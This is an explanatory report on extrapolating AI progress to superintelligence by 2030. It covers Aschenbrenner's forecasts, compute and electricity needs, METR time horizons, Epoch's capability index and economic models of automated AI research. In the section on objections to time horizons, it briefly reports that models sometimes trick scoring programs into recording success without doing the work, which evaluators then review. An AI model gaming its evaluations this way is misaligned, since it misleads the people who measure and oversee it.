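# Extrapolating AI progress to superintelligence: the forecasts, and the investment and electricity they imply

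## What is being extrapolated, and what do the boldest forecasts claim?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that its recent rate of growth will continue. Some researchers apply it to artificial intelligence by measuring how fast computing power has grown and how fast algorithms and test scores have improved. They extend these trends to about 2030, then estimate what kind of AI would result and what it would cost to build and run. A few of them forecast superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The best-known case for this forecast is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that his forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

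A trend line alone doesn't show how far it can be reliably extrapolated. A seven-year-old who is 120 cm tall and grows 6 cm a year would, if that rate continued, reach a plausible 180 cm at seventeen but an implausible three metres at thirty-seven.

The quantities in AI forecasts multiply each year rather than adding a fixed amount, which makes the results much more sensitive to the growth rate. Something that quadruples every year for five years ends at 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 times its starting size. If it triples every year instead, it ends at 243 times, less than a quarter as much. Most of the growth also comes late. With quadrupling, the total reaches 256 times the starting size after four years, so the fifth year alone adds 768 times the starting size. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends heavily on whether growth stays on trend in the last year or two.

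### Measuring compute, money and power

Forecasters shorten these multiplications by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM is a factor of ten, so two make a factor of 100 and three make 1,000. An order of magnitude is a bigger step than everyday speech suggests. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for general readers in The New Atlantis, notes that a twelve-foot tyrannosaur is less than one order of magnitude taller than a two-foot rooster. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year, or by ten every two years.

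Forecasters mostly count arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one such operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and abilities, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP if trends hold. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many operations, and eight billion people each doing one sum a second would need about 400 billion years.

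Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation used each time someone runs it. Both need chips and electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that they use comparable amounts of compute.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A developer with 10 times the compute, and algorithms that need only a tenth as much of it, has raised effective compute 100 times. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which makes 1 OOM a year together, or a factor of 10,000 over four years. His headline figure for the four years after GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, is about 100,000. That is ten times higher, so he assumes somewhat faster growth than his rounded rates imply.

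A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one training run. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. GPT-4 is the usual example. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 older A100 chips. One H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so the GPT-4 cluster had a capacity of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

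Power is the rate at which energy is used, just as speed is the rate at which distance is covered. Gigawatts (GW) measure power, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the essay's chapter on industry, Aschenbrenner equates 1 GW with the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor and estimates that it would supply about a million average homes. A machine that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Oregon uses about 27 TWh a year, an average draw of about 3 GW.

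Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, rather than on running costs such as rent. People often give $100 million as the cost of training GPT-4, which is roughly what renting the chips for a few months would cost. Aschenbrenner estimates that building the cluster cost about $500 million. He argues that this is the relevant figure because nobody can simply rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months.

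### Measuring ability

AI ability has no natural unit, and forecasters have tried several. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. The hour describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

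Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human, like a remote colleague who can take on any desk job in the firm. Definitions vary, and a forecast's date means little without its definition. Aschenbrenner describes models as smart as experts with doctorates that "can work beside us as coworkers", but he defends a narrower claim, that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His evidence relies on school comparisons. He likens GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, while admitting that the analogy is highly imperfect. The New Atlantis objects that this argument reduces "general intelligence" to success on exams, programming problems and other things that are easy to score. The objection applies to the inference from test scores to a machine that can hold down a job, rather than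 to the trend in the scores themselves.

A superintelligent system would go beyond AGI, outperforming the best humans in almost every field of thought, including science and engineering, by as wide a margin as chess programs now outperform grandmasters. The proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Progress would build on itself like compound interest, but with an interest rate that also rises.

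### The chain of reasoning

The forecasts rest on a loop of separate links. More compute and better algorithms make AI more capable. Capable AI earns revenue, which draws investment. That investment pays for the chips and power needed for the next, larger round of compute.

GPT-4 shows how the loop is meant to work. Microsoft and OpenAI trained it on a cluster that cost perhaps $500 million. By Aschenbrenner's account, the two companies were soon reporting AI revenue of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue alone rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. On those figures the cluster had paid for itself, and a successor costing several billion looked like a reasonable bet. If that cluster also paid off, one costing tens of billions would follow.

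A company has to commit to its next cluster before it knows what the next model will earn, because chips can take a year to arrive, and land, permits and power connections take longer. Companies therefore invest before the revenue arrives, relying on expectations formed from the previous round of investment. Aschenbrenner likewise says that spending will keep climbing if the returns on the last order of chips keep coming in.

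The loop can also slow down. Suppose a new model costs ten times as much as the last one, but customers will pay only twice as much for it. Lenders and shareholders grow cautious, and the company trims its next order. The next cluster is smaller than the trend requires, so the next model improves by less, which gives customers less reason to pay more. A weakening at any one step is enough to cause this, because each round of growth depends on the one before.

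Epoch AI has examined what might weaken the trend. Models might stop improving with scale, the stock of human-written text might run out, electricity might fall short, or developers might decide that the next step costs too much. Epoch thinks none of these is likely to stop growth before 2030, though it does not rule them out. A slowdown would matter even if growth did not stop. If a quantity quadruples every year for three years and then doubles in each of the next two, it ends at 256 times its starting size, a quarter of what it would have reached by quadrupling throughout.

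In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own algorithms. Each gain in capability would directly help produce the next, so progress would depend less on further revenue and construction.

### The boldest claims, and who makes them

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He projected that by about 2030 a single training cluster would cost over $1 trillion and draw about 100 GW, more than 20% of US electricity production. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he reportedly forecast superintelligence in 2028. The source for this is *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), which relied on other outlets' accounts of the letter.

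Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at the top of his class in 2021. He worked briefly for a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only sought outside comments on a safety document. Two months later he published the essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley and said it relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

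He also runs an investment fund built on the thesis and named after the essay. The fund put most of its money into makers of processors and memory chips, cloud computing providers and power companies, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* It also holds a stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that the fund grew from $100 million to $40 billion, then lost most of that in July 2026, when chip shares fell and lenders demanded their money. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports that assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion. Dina reports that the letter to investors gives a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September. The fund was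 still up for the year because it had made very large gains in the spring.

Aschenbrenner gains if other investors come to share his view. Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. These interests are a reason to check his numbers, most of which rest on public estimates. The fund's results are limited evidence about his forecast, because share prices follow what investors already expect and borrowed money magnified both the gains and the losses. The fund could have collapsed in July even if every trend in computing had continued.

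Four other organisations provide projections to compare with Aschenbrenner's. Epoch AI extrapolates many of the same inputs as he does but reaches milder conclusions. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's study of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, models when AI could take over AI research and published the scenario *AI 2027*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, projects how much electricity data centres will use but does not forecast superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

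### Right about one link, wrong about another

Because the links are separate, a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the next. Companies might spend as much as Aschenbrenner projected and get very good software that falls well short of superintelligence, in which case his spending forecast would be right but his main conclusion wrong. The spending might still be profitable, because an office assistant could be worth $100 a month without being an AGI. Aschenbrenner points out that if a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers each paid that much, they would bring in more than $100 billion a year.

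In Epoch AI's forecast, large gains in computing and AI capability do not always bring quick practical results. Epoch AI considers present trends a strong baseline to 2030, and expects clusters that cost over $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power. By then, it expects AI to write complex scientific software from plain instructions and help mathematicians formalise proofs. It predicts an eventual productivity gain of 10–20% within scientists' tasks. But it expects that few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from today's AI tools, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years regardless of what the software can do.

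AGI might also arrive without the trillion-dollar cluster. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, and that developers might use the larger one to train and run superintelligence. Retellings often omit this distinction. The New Atlantis, for example, presents a trillion dollars a year as the price of AGI itself. On the essay's own terms, a failure to build the 100 GW cluster by 2030 would count against its forecast of investment and power, but not against its forecast of AGI by 2027.

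## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and how far can the trend be carried?

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of AGI by 2027 on growth in effective compute. He estimates that it will grow about as much in the four years after GPT-4 as it did between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compares the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and expects the next four years to take models about as far again. Other researchers measure models' abilities rather than their inputs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can finish, and Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index.

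### Counting orders of magnitude

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Aschenbrenner adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he thinks another 2 OOMs of compute are very likely, if the largest cluster costs tens of billions of dollars, and 3 are plausible, if it costs more than $100 billion. He expects better algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, for a total of 3 to 6, and his best guess is about 5.

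The range is wide. The second increase matches the first only if it is at least 4.5 orders of magnitude, and an increase of 3 orders of magnitude would be about 30 times too small.

The figure for algorithms is less certain than the one for compute, because leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. The longest record comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a given score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider margins of error. Aschenbrenner also notes that the cost of getting about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, fell roughly a thousandfold in less than two years. But that is the cost of running a model, and he concedes that savings there may not carry over to training.

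Aschenbrenner then adds gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples include letting the model work through a problem step by step, giving it tools such as a web browser, and training it further on human ratings of its answers. METR tested versions of the same underlying model, GPT-4, on a set of computer tasks. The bare model solved 5% of them, the version OpenAI first released solved 20%, and a version with better late-stage training and tools solved nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner cannot measure these gains on the same scale as compute, though he thinks they matter about as much.

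The largest gain he hoped for was from letting models think longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. He estimated that 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as 1,000 times more training compute, if a trade-off that one researcher had found in the board game Hex also held for language models.

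None of this establishes that equal steps in effective compute give equal steps in ability. Experiments do show that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute grows, and OpenAI found a similarly smooth trend on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute. But Aschenbrenner's argument also requires school ages to be evenly spaced along the line. School ages put abilities in order without measuring the distance between them, so nobody can check whether the step from high-school student to AI researcher equals the step from preschooler to high-school student. He also has only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 to calibrate with. Test scores don't supply a unit either. The best score on MATH rose from about 5% to 50% in a year, then took about two more years to pass 90%. Aschenbrenner remarks that finding a steady trend usually means finding the right graph, but the choice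 of graph also determines which steps look equal.

A forecaster who counted only training compute and its efficiency would also have underestimated progress in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that models made large gains in mathematics and science that year, mostly without larger training runs. Developers achieved these gains by training models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. This supports Aschenbrenner's hopes for unhobbling.

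Aschenbrenner does not extend the trend far past 2030. He expects effective compute to grow by more than 10 orders of magnitude this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Much of the difference comes from spending, which cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster costs $1 trillion. He expects progress to be slow after the early 2030s, and writes that AGI could be a long way off if the current rapid growth does not produce it.

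### METR's time horizon

AI models usually get nearly everything right on a test soon after it appears. Researchers then write a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. METR got around this problem by ranking tasks from different tests by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 new short ones. The combined set ran from one-second tasks to 16-hour ones, all in software or research, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

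METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. (For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.) Each model then tries each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, in which METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the model's successes and failures. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

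p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, as the definition requires.

A two-hour horizon means about even odds of success across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Completing a series of short tasks does not establish a longer horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

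The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. METR later calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a recent doubling time of four months. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold with a doubling time of 207 days, eightfold with four months and about 17-fold with 89 days.

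Compared with Aschenbrenner's count, these rates suggest that the same increase in compute does not always produce the same gain in ability. If effective compute grew tenfold every year throughout, each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 3.4 on the older trend and about eight on the recent one. Either effective compute began to grow faster, or each tenfold increase began to yield a larger gain.

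Part of the growth could come from the way time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the human time it takes doubles. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. But this does not explain the recent speed-up. On Lee's figures, models took 21 months to go from four minutes to 40, mostly within the range where tasks are almost equally hard, doubling about every six months. They then went from 40 minutes to twelve hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, even though gains in that range are harder.

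### Epoch's index and single benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a broader range of tests than METR does. Epoch gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing these numbers so that the gap between them best predicts how the model does on that test. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. The best models' scores rise from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

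Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb for converting these points into time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, a difference of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the recent METR rate. The rule comes from METR's own sample, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Forecasters have also used the index to estimate horizons longer than METR can measure. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of it to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

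Whether progress sped up again in 2026 depends on which models are counted. METR reported on 5 November that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The calculation included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump, at the Claude Mythos model of spring 2026, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors.

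A forecaster can also extend the scores on one test. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study for Google DeepMind, argues that once models begin to make progress on a task, further scaling tends to bring predictable improvement. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% in spring 2024, the best models scored about 75% that December, and by October 2025 they scored 85%. The odds of a right answer roughly doubled each time, from 1.5 to 1, to 3 to 1, to nearly 6 to 1, even though the gains shrank from 15 points to 10. One more doubling would bring the score to about 92%, which would leave the test little room to measure further improvement.

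Epoch says this method can predict progress on existing tests on which models are already improving, but not when AGI will arrive. Existing tests may leave out the human tasks that AI finds hardest, and nobody knows how much more scaling it would take to fix the remaining weaknesses, or whether that would also take new ideas. High scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

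### From twelve hours to a working year

The time horizon is easier to extrapolate, because its unit means the same thing at every length. Suppose the trend starts from twelve hours in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A working month of about 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives how long after February 2026 the trend would reach each length.

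| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* starts from an earlier point and projects that AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 if time horizons double every four months. Its author jokingly calls the exercise irresponsible.

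The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5.3 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, the projected date for a month-long horizon moves from May to about October 2027. If it was 66 hours, a model on the trend would have reached a month-long horizon in July 2026. The date therefore varies by about 15 months, as much as it does between the fastest and slowest doubling times. For a horizon of a working year, the growth rate matters more than the starting point because the trend has to continue for longer.

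METR prefers an exponential to a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to fit such a curve, but it also means the data cannot rule out a ceiling on task length somewhere between twelve hours and a year.

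Even a model that reached a year-long horizon on schedule would succeed only about half the time at self-contained software projects that take a competent newcomer a year. That would be competent human work rather than superintelligence, and METR's scale cannot include tasks that no human can do. The result would also be hard to check, because METR would have to pay a programmer for a year to time even one such task, and it would need many tasks to fit a curve. The model could still change the world, since METR finds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and a company could run many copies at once.

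### Objections to the time horizon

METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, warned that the results are "extremely noisy". The noise affects the newest measurements far more than the earlier ones, which run from seconds to a few hours, because METR has many more tasks in that range. The uncertainty is also greater above the central estimate than below it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the bottom is less than half the central estimate, because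 a model that solves most of the hardest tasks could be much better than the tasks can measure.

Cheating makes the newest figures even more uncertain. A model can sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for signs of this, and human reviewers decide how to score the suspicious ones. With 31 long tasks and six runs at each, the long end of the curve depends on fewer than 200 runs, so a few dozen such decisions can move the horizon noticeably. The right way to score a hack isn't obvious, because counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure means assuming that the model could not have done the task honestly.

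Another complaint about the 50% standard is that few employers would keep someone who failed at half their assignments. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) sets out METR's original measurements, in which GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the odds of success from even to 4 to 1 therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of 5.5. If success follows a logistic curve, each further fourfold rise in the odds would shorten it by the same factor, to under five minutes at 94% success and under one minute at 98%.

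METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher reliability is only delayed. At four months per doubling, it takes about ten months to go from 50% to 80% and about two and a half years to go from 50% to 98%. The second figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure those. How much the delay matters depends on the job. A programmer who can test the result in a minute may accept a tool that works half the time, but a payroll department would not.

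Critics also question human time as a measure of difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but calls the measure flawed. One task, a program for matching payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, and he doubts that this time measures how hard the job is for a machine. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends the measure with evidence that human time strongly predicts which tasks models get right. METR suggests that this is because agents have more trouble linking many steps together than carrying out any one of them. Fithian's results support the relationship between human time and model success, except for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

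In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background of someone who does the job every day. If every time is too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would also distort the doubling time, and METR has to guess most often for the longest tasks.

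The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: in METR's tasks, a program scores the result, no one else is involved, resources are seldom tight and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. METR also found similar exponential growth outside software, in areas including self-driving and computer use, though from very different starting levels and with weaker data.

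Naam tries to measure the gap with records from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time at real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons projected from the Epoch index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Part of this gap was expected, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Further progress could close the rest, since even a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months.

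But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections imply, which would widen the gap rather than close it. A few months of data from one company cannot settle this. Researchers also tend to give better tools harder jobs, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the tools improved. Still, these figures come from the kind of work that AI takes over in the boldest forecasts, and they are much less impressive than METR's.

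METR has begun to test for the missing qualities. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said the weak results on the open-ended ones did not surprise him. Developers have made their fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the model can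 train on the result. Developers have no such check for choosing a new research direction, which AI systems would have to do for themselves in a fully automated intelligence explosion.

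## Could AI that does AI research carry progress to superintelligence?

A trend that brings AI to human level does not, by itself, bring it to superintelligence by 2030. At Aschenbrenner's rounded rates, effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. If models match human AI researchers at the end of 2027, three more years at that rate would add about 3 OOMs, less than the 4.5 to 6 he counts between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That might turn a competent AI researcher into an excellent one, but a superintelligent system has to outclass the best humans at almost everything.

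Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to carry AI progress to superintelligence. Once a model can do an AI researcher's job, he expects its developer to run hundreds of millions of copies, which he thinks would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Algorithmic efficiency has grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so a decade's progress is about 5 OOMs, and algorithms would have to improve at least ten times as fast as they do now.

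A tenfold speed-up looks small compared with the growth in the number of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Frontier companies employ thousands. Hundreds of millions of copies would be roughly 100,000 times as many researchers, so Aschenbrenner can allow for an enormous amount of wasted effort. The dispute is over how much research speeds up when only the number of researchers grows.

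### A model of the feedback loop

Economists approach this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β, so if β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as software improves. *The Economics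 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which need ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

Human research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, but AI research effort can grow as software improves, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. Tom Davidson included this feedback in an early formal model of AI progress, his 2023 "compute-centric framework" for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In the simplest version, research effort R rises in proportion to the software level A, so the growth rate of A becomes A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates without limit if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

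Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next four doublings take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Software is 32 times better after 34 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of them adds up to only 41 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. Something outside the equation, such as a physical limit or a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress before then.

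If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last: 12 months, then 17, 24, 34 and 48. The same 32-fold improvement takes more than eleven years, compared with five at a steady pace.

AI does all the research in both cases, so automating AI research isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it.

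Growth can also slow after a very fast start. If a developer suddenly has 100,000 times as much research effort, the growth rate immediately rises tenfold even if λ is only 0.2. After that, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually compare the two exponents by estimating their ratio, r = λ/β, from history. The threshold for acceleration is r = 1. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, which puts r at 1, the threshold. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted across every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. If effort still triples, that makes r about 2.1.

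Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that with ratios like these, and no other bottleneck, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Aschenbrenner's argument requires that pace, but progress would reach it only at the end of the eighteen months. In the simple model, those eighteen months produce about four years of progress at today's rate. Ten years of such progress takes only two months longer, but by then the pace has risen about 400-fold, and it is hard to believe that no other bottleneck would have slowed it.

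A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research group Forethought, also examined the historical record. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the report, the record doesn't suggest that better software alone is enough to make software progress accelerate. AI would also have to add to the research effort.

These ratios come from a short period in which people did nearly all the research, and r could fall once AI systems have used up the easier ideas. The estimates also mostly describe the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. If savings in training don't fully carry over to running models, R grows more slowly than A, and r has to exceed 1 by some margin before growth accelerates.

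### Experiments need compute

AI research is largely experimental. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to test it by training a model, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. Making a million copies of an AI researcher wouldn't add any chips for experiments, and the copies would need chips to run on.

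How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers and compute for experiments start out equally important, and the number of researchers grows a millionfold while compute stays the same. In the standard formula, research output rises about 250,000 times if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double. If σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all, just as hiring more drivers doesn't help a firm with one van.

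Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, for frontier AI research. They used changes in the price of researchers relative to the price of compute, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without much more compute. The alternative model accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest training runs. In that model, σ is close to 0, so extra researchers achieve little unless compute grows too.

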